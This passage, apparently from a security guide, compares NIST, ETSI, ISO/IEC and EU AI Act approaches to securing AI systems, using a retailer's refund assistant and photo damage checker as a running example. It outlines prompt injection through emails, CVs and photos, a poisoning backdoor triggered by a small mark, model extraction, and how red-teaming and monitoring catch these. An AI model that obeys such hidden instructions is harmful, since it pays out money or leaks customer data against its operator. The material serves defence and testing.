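| CM-02, baseline configuration | Yes | Records machine learning libraries, model settings and data pipelines |
| CM-04, impact analyses | Yes | Allows for small changes that alter a model's behaviour |
| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Yes | Adds a scan after significant changes to the model or pipeline |
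| SI-04(02), automated monitoring | Yes | Looks for poisoning, evasion and extraction |
| SA-11(02), threat modelling by developers | No | Tracks weaknesses in models, datasets and tools |
| SA-15(01), quality metrics | No | Holds back a model that misses its targets |
| SA-15(08), reuse of threat information | No | Applies lessons from earlier models |
| SC-05(03), detecting denial of service | No | Watches for uncontrolled queries and runaway retraining |
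| SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration | No | Tests whether outsiders can extract data about the model or its training |
| SI-03(08), detecting unauthorised commands | No | Checks inputs for system commands |

The six controls outside the baseline also come from SP 800-53, as existing enhancements written for systems in general. NIST changes no control's requirement and sets a value for only one, the timing of scans under RA-05. Everything else it adds is discussion. It also lists 48 further candidates, all from the existing catalogue, including input validation, output filtering and records of where components came from.

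For predictive AI, an organisation with the moderate baseline therefore mostly needs to extend controls it already has and adopt some that the baseline doesn't require. This supports Lai and Spring's view of AI as a type of software and techUK's request for additions to existing standards, but the evidence is weaker than the count makes it look. The project matches attacks to controls in SP 800-53, so it was bound to find mostly existing controls. NIST also chose the eleven as illustrations and invited proposals for controls that the catalogue lacks.

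An existing control can also require new work. On an ordinary network, a team can carry out SC-07(10) by blocking large outbound files. To protect a model, the team must detect someone reconstructing the model's training data from thousands of permitted answers. NIST recommends testing for this but doesn't explain how to do it reliably, so an organisation could adopt the control and still be unable to detect membership inference.

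The entry for SI-03(08) shows the danger of relying too much on older practice. NIST suggests checking input for system commands, much as security teams check for SQL injection. This makes sense for a model that receives rows of numbers or passes text to a database. But a company could carry out the recruitment use case with a language model that reads CVs, the example David C used to argue that prompt injection is not like SQL injection. A filter for system commands would miss an ordinary sentence asking the model to recommend the applicant, so the overlay for generative AI will need a different entry.

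### Five volumes and no draft

NIST plans to publish the overlays in a series of Interagency Reports (IR). It revised the titles between January and May 2026:

| Volume | Subject | Closest match at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology | All its AI systems |
| IR 8605A | Securing predictive AI | Damage checker |
| IR 8605B | Securing generative AI | Language model behind the assistant |
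| IR 8605C | Developing secure AI systems | The supplier, and the retailer's data team |
| IR 8605D | Securing AI agents | Refund assistant |

No draft of any volume seems to have appeared. At the start of December 2026, NIST's project page offered only the January outline for download. NIST first hoped to release a draft for the first use case in autumn 2025. In January it expected drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A between April and June 2026. In May, Pillitteri told reporters to expect the predictive overlay in the summer and the agent overlay between late summer and early autumn, according to Washington Technology. NIST aimed to finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources.

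The delay matters most for agents. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received more than 500 responses to its request for information on agent security, and NIST plans to use them in the agent overlay. NIST will also have to update the overlays as its catalogue of attacks changes. The outline takes its attack identifiers from the catalogue's 2025 edition, which lacks the index of attacks on agents that NIST added in the November draft.

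For now, a retailer can copy the method but not the finished list. It could go through its own threat model, find controls in SP 800-53 that would interrupt each attack, and write a sentence or two about how each control applies to the assistant.

### Thirteen principles and the people responsible

The European Standard, which grew out of the UK Code of Practice, is already complete. ETSI arranges its principles by the phases of a system's life:

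| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected |
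| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Each principle has numbered provisions, and most of them name the party that must act. This is the largest difference from the NIST outline, whose sample controls address "the organisation" as a whole. Principle 8, for example, applies mainly to developers, while developers, system operators and data custodians share the duty to keep an inventory. The retailer has all three roles for its damage checker.

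The retailer's role in the refund assistant is less obvious. ETSI defines a developer as whoever creates or adapts an AI model "and/or system". The supplier is a developer of the language model, but the retailer wrote the system prompt and connected the refund tool, so it probably counts as a developer of the assistant too. If the retailer thinks of itself only as a customer, it could overlook half of its duties.

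### What the main provisions require

ETSI requires ("shall") developers and operators to analyse threats and manage the risks. It only recommends ("should") regular reviews that address AI-specific attacks, and gives data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion as examples. (Model inversion means inferring sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs.) Prompt injection, the retailer's most expensive risk, isn't among the three examples, though the standard's introduction mentions it. An operator who builds a threat model from the examples alone could leave it out.

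ETSI's provision on permissions requires developers and operators to grant an AI system that interacts with other systems only the permissions it needs to function, and to assess the risk of those permissions. The finance team account that can refund any order to any card doesn't meet this requirement. To comply, the retailer would give the assistant its own account, which could open only the sender's orders and refund only the original card. The provision leads to much the same result as AC-06, and a non-specialist can understand it without knowing the NIST catalogue. However, AC-06 comes with advice about separate identities that ETSI doesn't give.

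Developers must also manage the risk from model functions that the system doesn't need. Suppose the retailer's rented language model accepts images. The damage checker already examines the photos, so the assistant only needs the checker's result. If the software also sends each photo to the language model, a fraudster can place a card with instructions for the model beside the vase. The retailer can prevent this by leaving photos out of the prompt. The supplier can't, because it doesn't know what the retailer uses the model for and other customers need images.

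Developers must publish cryptographic hashes for model components they hand to others, so that a company can check the weights it downloads. A separate provision requires operators to have ways of authenticating their assets, so they are expected to do some checking themselves. Neither provision helps much with a model behind an API. The retailer never receives the weights, so it can't check them against a hash and relies on the supplier's word about which version it is using.

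A hash can't reveal poisoned training data, so ETSI addresses it through data provenance. Developers who train on public data must document how they obtained it, where it came from and how they used it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. Suppose someone reports that an attacker had planted text on a recipe site from 3 to 5 March. A developer with these records can check whether it collected the affected pages on those days. Without the collection time, it would know only that the site was in the data, not whether its copy was clean.

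Such records don't prevent poisoning, and they are useful only if someone discovers the attack. They are still worth keeping because Souly and colleagues needed so few documents to plant a backdoor. But the provision covers public sources, and the retailer's training photos come from its customers. A more relevant requirement for these photos is that developers, custodians and operators must check and clean data and inputs, and repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. The data team should therefore check the new photos every month, not only when it first builds the checker.

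ETSI requires developers to notify operators, and operators to notify users, about unresolved threats, but it only recommends that the notices describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it. A supplier could arguably meet the requirement with one line in its documentation saying that prompt injection remains possible. A useful notice would state which safeguards the supplier had tested, how often attacks still succeeded, and which permissions the retailer should withhold from a model that reads email from strangers.

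ETSI requires AI systems to be designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it also admits that higher risk remains after controls. The two provisions are compatible if the requirement applies to the whole system. If David C is right, nobody can promise that a language model that reads email will withstand these attacks. The model may follow a malicious instruction, but the payment system still blocks any payment over $2,000. Because risk remains after controls, a retailer can comply with every provision and still face a risk that its finance director should refuse to accept.

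### ISO/IEC 27090

A third source of guidance, ISO/IEC 27090, addresses security threats specific to AI systems. It applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI. ISO/IEC (2026) published the first edition on 14 October 2026, after four years of work.

The standard covers at least a dozen attacks, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection, according to *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IsecT. Each attack gets about a page, which describes the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and reduce it. An annex maps the attacks to assets and to stages of a system's life. The standard is therefore most useful at step 3 of NIST's method, when a team knows which attack it is worried about and wants to see the options for dealing with it.

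The standard also discusses how one control can affect another, which plain lists of controls tend to omit. For example, logging every prompt would help the retailer detect attempts to copy the damage checker, but it would also create a new store of customers' letters and addresses that someone could steal.

IsecT criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely disregarding accidents and insiders. Paying little attention to accidents is reasonable for a security standard, so long as someone else in the organisation handles bugs and bias. Neglecting insiders is more serious, because the retailer's threat model includes a clerk who obtains refunds for a friend.

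ISO/IEC 27090 offers guidance on threats and doesn't divide the work between developers and operators as ETSI does. It can supplement the other two approaches but doesn't replace them.

### Matching the approach to the organisation

A US federal agency should build on SP 800-53. Its staff already choose controls from the catalogue and its assessors have procedures for checking them, so a separate AI standard would create a second set of records. The agency can apply the four steps now and replace its own notes with NIST's text when the volumes appear. It could also borrow from ETSI when it writes contracts, for instance by requiring suppliers to report threats they can't resolve.

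An agency's likely mistake is to reuse an old approval without checking the AI system. Suppose it approved AC-06, the least privilege control, for its office network three years ago. A team now sets up a model to screen CVs on the same network and copies that approval into its file, even though the training pipeline runs under a shared administrator's account. A hurried assessor could pass this, because NIST put the AI material in the control's discussion and left the requirement unchanged. The file should therefore hold evidence about the model itself, such as a list of every account that can change its training data or weights.

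For a small operator such as the retailer, ETSI's standard is the better starting point. It is short, it is finished, and the retailer can begin with the provisions for operators. Here are five controls that the retailer might choose, with the nearest match in each source:

| Control | ETSI provision | NIST control |
|---|---|---|
| Give the assistant its own limited account | Permissions only as required | AC-06, least privilege |
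| Leave photos out of the language model's prompt | Risks from unneeded functions | CM-07, least functionality |
| Record who sent and who labelled each training photo | Checks on data, repeated at revisions | SR-04, provenance |
| Keep a clean copy of the damage checker | Ability to restore a known good state | CP-09, system backup |
| Delete last year's checker and its photos from the test server | Secure disposal | SR-12, component disposal |

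CM-07, CP-09 and SR-12 are not among the outline's eleven samples or its 48 further candidates. They are in the moderate baseline, so NIST assumes organisations already have them. A retailer that followed the overlay line by line could test for data extraction and still have no backup. Missing base controls are the main danger when a small organisation uses an overlay, and the danger grows if the overlay lists an enhancement without its base control. For example, SC-07(10) does little for a company that has no guarded boundary to add it to.

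ETSI's standard has a milder form of this problem. It requires secure software supply chain processes and suitable access controls but doesn't explain how to set them up. The retailer should first put ordinary protections in place, such as prompt software updates and a second login step for staff, and then add the AI provisions.

ETSI's standard places the most requirements on model developers, including hashes, data records, tests and limits on how fast customers can query an API. ETSI acknowledges that some provisions apply less well to developers who release open-source models. The standard also requires "proportionate protections" for confidential weights and training data, where a leading developer needs the most help, but doesn't define them. A developer that expects attacks from states would need far more detail, and RAND's list of 38 attack routes is a better source.

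NIST may eventually supply some of the detail. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a planned mapping from SP 800-53 to SP 800-218A, NIST's guide to secure development of generative AI, and to draft guidance on preventing misuse of models. Developers can already use SP 800-218A. A developer that sells to both European companies and US agencies will probably need to carry out the duties ETSI sets out and describe its controls in NIST's terms.

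Duties can also be missed when several companies supply and run a system, and ETSI's roles don't fully prevent this. Suppose the retailer bought the refund assistant from its help desk software vendor, which rents the language model from a developer. ETSI's definition of a system operator includes businesses that deploy AI for others under contract, so both the vendor and the retailer could be operators. Each might assume the other had limited the assistant's permissions. The developer might send its notice about unresolved threats to the vendor, which might not pass it on to the retailer. The standard recommends, but doesn't require, that operators obtain assurance when an outside party is responsible for a risk.

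The problem extends beyond ETSI's standard. NIST reported that participants in working sessions on the Cyber AI Profile said ownership of AI risk was unclear while their organisations hurried to adopt the technology. In its November 2026 report on incident management, NIST said the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users still need clarifying.

The retailer can avoid much of this by adding two columns to its list of controls, one for the person or company that carries out each control and one for the evidence that they have done so. "Supplier" isn't enough in the first column if the contract doesn't mention the control. For the assistant's permissions, the first column could name the head of IT security, and the second could refer to a dated list of everything the account can do.

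## Testing, monitoring and responding to incidents

A dated list of permissions shows that someone limited the refund assistant's account on that day, but not that the limit stops a hidden instruction or will still be in place in six months. To find out, the retailer has to attack its own system, repeat the attacks when something changes, and monitor the system in between.

### Testing before release

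ETSI requires developers to carry out a security assessment that includes testing everything they release. Operators must also do their own testing before deploying a system, with the developer's support. ETSI also recommends using independent testers whose skills suit the AI system. The programmer who wrote the retailer's email filter will tend to test the attacks it was written to stop, and a website security specialist may never have written a prompt injection.

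The refund cap and the language model need different kinds of tests. For the cap, a tester requests a refund of $2,000, then one of $2,000.01, then two of $1,500 in response to the same email. If the payment system accepts the first and correctly blocks the others, the result applies to every possible email, because the rule doesn't depend on wording.

A test of a model supports only a narrow conclusion. If testers send 300 hostile emails and none of them works, the attacks' true success rate is probably below 1%, but only for similar emails and the same model version, system prompt and tools.

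A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one, because a single successful attack proves that the system is vulnerable. The tester can add the email used in that attack to the test set and try it again after every change.

ETSI also recommends checking whether outsiders could use a model's outputs to work out private details of the model or its training data. The retailer is the developer of its damage checker, so its own data team is responsible for this check. If replies to customers included the checker's score, a fraud group could alter a photo and see whether it was getting closer to approval.

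### What a conformance assessment adds

ETSI's companion specification, TS 104 216, is about evaluating AI systems against the European Standard, or "conformance assessment" as the specification's title puts it. The assessor checks whether an organisation meets each provision, which is different from testing whether an attack fails.

Some provisions are easy to assess, such as whether a company has published a policy for reporting flaws. The requirement to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks is much harder to assess, because the standard doesn't set an acceptable success rate for attacks. One assessor might pass an assistant that obeys 2% of hostile emails, and another might fail it. A certificate of conformance is therefore decent evidence that a supplier has the expected processes, but weak evidence of how often prompt injections succeed.

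An assessment also goes out of date as the system changes. In January, ETSI (2026) announced another specification, TS 104 008, and said that "point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient" for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. The specification sets out automated, ongoing assessment of quality, safety and transparency as well as security. Software can check facts such as which accounts can issue refunds, but people still have to decide whether a 2% attack success rate is acceptable.

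### When the supplier changes the model

ETSI requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, so the retailer can't rely only on the supplier's results. Operators must also tell users before updating a model. ETSI recommends that developers treat "major" updates as new models, but it doesn't define "major". The retailer would do better to retest after any change to the model, because even a small change in the weights may affect how it handles a particular email.

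The simplest retest is to send the same emails to the old and new versions. Suppose 3 of 300 hostile emails work on the old version and 9 on the new one. Even if the two versions were equally resistant, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven. The retailer shouldn't wait for better statistics before investigating, though. It can send each successful email another 20 times to both versions to see whether any of them reliably works on the new one.

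Some test emails should be genuine complaints, since a model that refuses every refund would pass all the hostile ones. The team should also keep some hostile emails away from whoever adjusts the filter, because otherwise the filter may be fitted to the test.

### NIST's proof about fixed safeguards

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from doing what its owner has forbidden. The proof extends the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic always leaves some true statements unproved. NIST concluded that organisations should abandon "one and done" security and keep monitoring and updating.

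The paper behind the announcement is *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which IEEE Security & Privacy published in May 2026. Its central theorem concerns both a policy that blocks certain prompts and a checker, which is a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. According to the theorem, for every such checker there is a true statement that it can't verify, whatever proof it receives.

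Vassilev assumes that prompts can be of any length, that computing power is unlimited, and that everything an AI system does is computation. The policy must also block infinitely many prompts. Vassilev argues that it does because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence about the weather.

The proof adapts a 1974 version of Gödel's result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

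1. Choose a number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Write a search program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
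3. This search program is short. It contains *n* once, and even a billion takes only 30 bits to write down. The rest of the program has a fixed length, so for a large enough *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than *n* bits would have output a prompt that no program that short can output. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker can't verify the statement for any of the prompts it is true of.

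This argument proves a result about the lengths of programs, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy. The unverifiable truth is about how long a program must be to output *x*, not whether *x* is harmful or whether a filter would catch it. And *x* comes from the set of prompts that the policy, by definition, blocks.

The theorem can apply even to a filter that stops every hidden instruction. Suppose the retailer's order-tracking page accepts only eight-digit order numbers. The filter blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, and there are truths about the blocked prompts that no checker can verify. But no hidden instruction can get through, because the only permitted inputs are 100 million numbers.

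The version for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length, has another problem. Vassilev allows for the case where programs of *n* bits or fewer can output every blocked prompt. The statement is then false and the checker correctly rejects it, but Vassilev counts this as satisfying a theorem that was supposed to establish an unverifiable truth.

That case isn't rare either, because the search program has to contain the checker. If the checker includes a filtering model with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the search program is more than 16 billion bits long, and step 4 needs an *n* larger than that. A prompt of a million tokens, at Vassilev's average of four characters each, takes about 32 million bits, and a program that prints it is hardly any longer. So the statement is false for every prompt, and the contradiction never arises.

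Nobody seems to have published a critique of the proof, but related work gives reasons for caution. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed such theorems and found that some have implicit assumptions that limit their use, but also concluded that the deductive ones rule out 100% guarantees of security. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that any fixed, reliable verifier will fail to certify some behaviour that complies with the policy, which is closer to what the mathematics supports. A system that blocked whatever it couldn't certify would refuse some harmless requests, but it wouldn't let an attack through.

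NIST's practical conclusion may still be right. A filter for open-ended language has to separate harmful text from harmless text that can look almost the same. Contestants in 2025 also eventually broke every model they attacked, which is stronger evidence than the theorem because it comes from actual attacks.

Even a sound proof that every fixed set of safeguards has a hole wouldn't show that updating helps, because the updated set is also finite and would have a hole too. Vassilev accepts this, and told NIST that the goal is to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford. The proof wouldn't establish whether updates achieve that, since it doesn't address how much exploits cost to find. The retailer would have to measure, before and after each update, how long skilled testers need to find an email that gets past the safeguards.

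NIST's announcement recommends continuous red teaming (testing by people who play the attacker), continuous updates, and "operational resilience", meaning limits on damage and quick recovery. Resilience has the best support, since it helps even when a malicious prompt gets through. Vassilev's remark that some prompt can potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure" is too broad, because a hidden instruction may manipulate the language model but can't raise a refund cap enforced outside it.

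### What to monitor

ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do, and recommends analysing the logs for unexpected behaviour. But AI infrastructure is often not logged, according to James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike (talk summarised in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, 2026).

For each email, the retailer should record the model version, the complete prompt (including the order record and help pages that the software added), every tool request and the payment system's response. ETSI also recommends that developers log changes to system prompts. Without these records, an investigator may know that the assistant paid a refund but not what it had read beforehand. The retailer should store the log where the assistant's account can't alter it.

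| Sign | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| The payment system rejects several refunds above the cap | Someone is testing hidden instructions |
| Many accounts send nearly identical photos | A fraud group is looking for the checker's weak points, or copying it |
| The assistant opens an order that the sender didn't place | An injection is after another customer's address |
| Answers to a fixed set of test emails change overnight | The supplier has updated the model without notice |

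Signs of model extraction depend on what an attacker can query. A company that sells access to a model can look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematically varied requests. ETSI gives rate limits as an example of a control against reverse engineering. At the retailer, each query to the damage checker requires an order and a complaint, so the team should look for similar complaints.

A careful attacker may not show up in averages. Suppose the checker examines 1,000 photos a month and labels about 700 of them "damaged". That number will vary by chance between roughly 670 and 730. If a fraud group uses a backdoor ten times in a month, the total rises to about 710, which is too small a change to notice. But if staff look at 50 randomly chosen approvals each month, they have about an even chance of seeing at least one of the ten fraudulent photos in the first month, and nearly a 90%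 chance within three months.

Gradual changes are the hardest to spot without a record of earlier behaviour. Robert Saul, who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, told the same workshop that "silent drift" in a model may not set off conventional alarms. The retailer can measure normal behaviour during the first weeks after release, when its tests are recent, and compare behaviour in later months with that baseline.

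### Containing an attack and restoring the system

When the logs show a successful injection, withdrawing the agent's permissions often makes more sense than the usual response of disconnecting the affected computer. The retailer can disable the refund tool and let the agent keep drafting replies for clerks to check. Stopping the agent abruptly is also risky, because it may have paid a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded, and a clerk could then pay the refund again.

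ETSI requires a recovery plan that operators and developers have tested, and recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". For the assistant, that means keeping earlier copies of the system prompt, help pages and permissions. The retailer can return to an earlier language model only if the supplier still offers it.

Recovery is harder when training data is suspect. Suppose the data team retrains the checker on the first of every month. On 20 September, a clerk notices that many fraudulent claims included a photo with the same small mark in the corner. The earliest marked photo arrived on 14 May, so the 1 June version was the first trained on one. If the team keeps only the current version and the three before it, all four versions, from 1 June to 1 September, are suspect.

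With the May version in storage, the team could proceed like this:

1. Stop the monthly retraining, and have staff judge the photos.
2. Preserve the suspect photos and versions as evidence.
3. Restore the version of 1 May and test it on photos of intact goods, with and without the mark.
4. Remove the marked photos, and any others from the same accounts, from the training data.
5. Retrain from the May weights and repeat the tests.
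6. Review the refunds that the suspect versions approved.

It would be a mistake to start step 5 from the September weights, because they still reflect the deleted photos. The test in step 3 can find only a trigger the team already knows about. If the group also used a second mark, starting in March, the May version isn't clean. Old versions of a small image model take up little storage, so the retailer might as well keep two years of them, each with a list of its training photos.

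Saul warns that the engineers who know a model's history may never have taken part in an incident response. The data team should therefore practise this recovery with the security team. Practising would also show whether the May version still runs on the current software.

### Disclosing a flaw that has no patch

ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities. With ordinary software, the finder usually tells the maker privately, and they publish the details once the maker has released a fix. If a researcher finds wording that makes a language model follow instructions in a stranger's email, the supplier can train the model against that wording, but may never be able to say that the flaw is gone, so there may be no clear point at which to publish.

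When a researcher discovers an attack on a model, a reasonable compromise is to publish the conditions for the attack and the protection that works, but withhold the exact wording. Other operators can then protect themselves without the publication giving fraudsters a working attack. For example, the supplier could warn that the model sometimes follows instructions in email attachments, and advise operators not to let it send money after reading one. The researcher should also inform other suppliers, since wording that works on one model often works on others.

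The retailer is in a better position than the supplier because it can often stop the harm without fixing the model. Once it has limited refunds to the original card, it can tell its clerks and customers what happened and what has changed. ETSI recommends that developers and operators support the people affected during and after an incident, and agree in contracts how they will do so.

There is no good public list of security flaws that come from general tendencies of language models. A CVE entry describes a flaw in particular products and versions, but a general tendency of language models has no patched version to upgrade to. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked NIST for a database like CVE for AI, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

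### Gaps in evidence, information sharing and responsibility

More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended NIST's workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. NIST published the resulting report, IR 8621, in November. It lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among the areas for future work. NIST also intends to update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, last revised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025), and to explore new resources for model developers.

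Raunak and Cihon (2026) opened the workshop with *AI Incident Management*, in which they proposed separate work on attacks against AI and on harm from misuse or malfunction, such as a model inventing facts. The two categories can overlap. They class model theft as an attack, but copying a model by distillation to make an uncensored version as misuse. A supplier whose model was copied might need both sets of guidance.

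The speakers mostly agreed that the usual incident response cycle still applies, but differed on how much of it AI makes harder. Saul called it the same planning cycle with new assets and failures. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, argued that each phase has a specific weakness, and that investigations fail unless a company has already recorded what it needs to reproduce the agent's behaviour. Lambros has a commercial interest, but the point is sound. A language model may answer the same email differently tomorrow, so an investigator who has the email but not the model version and settings may be unable to repeat the failure.

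Public records of AI incidents are even less complete. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University compared them with records in aviation and computer security, and found that the AI records often lack information about the system involved and rely on second-hand accounts. Turri recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports. A company that would never publish the email used in a successful attack on its AI assistant might still share it with investigators in confidence.

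It is also unclear where to send a report. NIST-published slides from the AI Incident Database count about 23 bodies concerned with incident reporting, 19 industry centres for sharing threat information and 5 bodies connected with vulnerability databases. The Frontier Model Forum's slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), distinguish incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority about a particular event, from information sharing, a continuing exchange in several directions. People often confuse the two. If the retailer reports a fraud to an authority, another shop that uses the same model won't necessarily hear about it.

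The US government may set some of the rules for reporting AI incidents. In October, a White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). At the end of November, the task force was still weighing how companies should share the information (THE Journal, *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting*, 2026).

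Unclear responsibility is the gap that a small operator can do most to close. After a prompt injection attack, the supplier has the records of how its model ran, and the retailer has the emails and payments. Neither can reconstruct the attack alone, and the supplier may delete its records after a few weeks. The retailer's contract should specify which records the supplier keeps and for how long, how quickly it must answer questions about an incident, and whom to call at night.

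## What the law requires

Some security duties apply regardless of what a supplier's contract contains. In the European Union, these duties come mainly from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation with separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses and for the most capable models. The UK and the US rely more on voluntary guidance, although a customer or government department can require companies to follow it.

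| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Software that screens job applicants' CVs | The largest language models |
| Main security duties | Article 15 | Article 55 |
| Duties apply from | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2025 |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 |
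| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

The maximum fine is normally the higher of the two amounts, as Faisal (2026) notes for general-purpose models in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. For small companies with high-risk systems, it is the lower amount. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million that sells a CV screener can therefore be fined at most €60,000.

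### High-risk systems

Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the *provider*, which develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. ETSI calls roughly the same party the developer. A *deployer*, which uses the system at work, has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and keeping logs. A retailer that builds a CV screener for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

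Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. NIST's recruitment example would therefore be high-risk in the EU. The retailer's refund assistant isn't on the list, so Article 15 doesn't apply to it, even though the assistant can pay out money and a CV screener can't. An insurer's model for pricing life or health insurance is on the list, but its claims assistant probably isn't. The categories reflect possible harm to people's safety and rights, not how much a thief could take, so an organisation still needs its own ranking of risks.

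Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 15*. Robustness mostly concerns errors and faults, while cybersecurity concerns attackers. The distinction matters in practice because, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out, a model's outputs can change unexpectedly with or without an attacker.

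Article 15(5) requires, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, "confidentiality attacks" and "model flaws" (full sentence reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Like ETSI's standard, the article sets no acceptable success rate for attacks.

Article 15(5) doesn't name prompt injection, but it probably covers it. It has a general requirement that systems resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, and a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV is trying to alter the output. The hidden instruction could also count as an input designed to make a model "make a mistake", though one could object that the model is doing exactly what the text asks.

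The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus also clarifies the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These systems generally don't have to comply until their design changes significantly, which could discourage a provider from replacing a model that attackers have learned to fool.

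### The most capable general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and serve as the basis for many products. The Act presumes that such a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties therefore apply to the supplier of the retailer's language model, if the model is large enough, and not to the retailer.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, a web edition of the text, requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, test the model against attacks, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The cybersecurity duty mainly protects the provider's assets, such as the weights. If a stranger's email tricks the retailer's assistant into paying a refund, nobody has broken into the provider's model or buildings, so the retailer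 still needs its refund cap.

The Act doesn't define "adequate". Some of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which developers may choose to sign. Its Safety and Security chapter works as follows:

- **Attackers:** A signatory states which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and outside attackers who aren't states, along with any others it expects. In RAND's classes, that covers at least OC1 to OC3. Protection against states depends on whether the developer expects them to attack.
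- **Protections:** The signatory then chooses security measures that meet this goal. Models less capable than one that anyone can already download are exempt, since a thief would gain little from stealing them.
- **Incidents:** The signatory sends the authorities a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights.
- **Responsibility:** The signatory assigns four jobs, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people who do them enough money, staff, information and computing power.

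Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Providers must now comply with its information requests and, where necessary, give it access to their models, as Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, explained in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or remove it from the EU market, and impose fines.

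Enforcement still depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the EU to build the capacity to check those reports. The retailer has no part in this enforcement, but its assistant would stop working if the Commission took the underlying model off the market. The retailer should therefore choose and test a replacement model in advance.

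### Harmonised standards

A *harmonised standard* is one that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal for use with a particular law. If a provider follows it, the authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The provider then doesn't have to prove from scratch that its measures are "appropriate", although the presumption isn't absolute.

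ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European Standard but not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The letters "EN" show only that the European standards bodies have adopted it. In October 2026, the European Parliament's updated briefing *AI Act* (2025) reported only one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, which covers how providers manage quality. A company can use ETSI's standard as evidence of good practice, but following it doesn't create a presumption of compliance with Article 15.

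Developers may use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55 of the AI Act. The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of conformity. By October, the Commission hadn't yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

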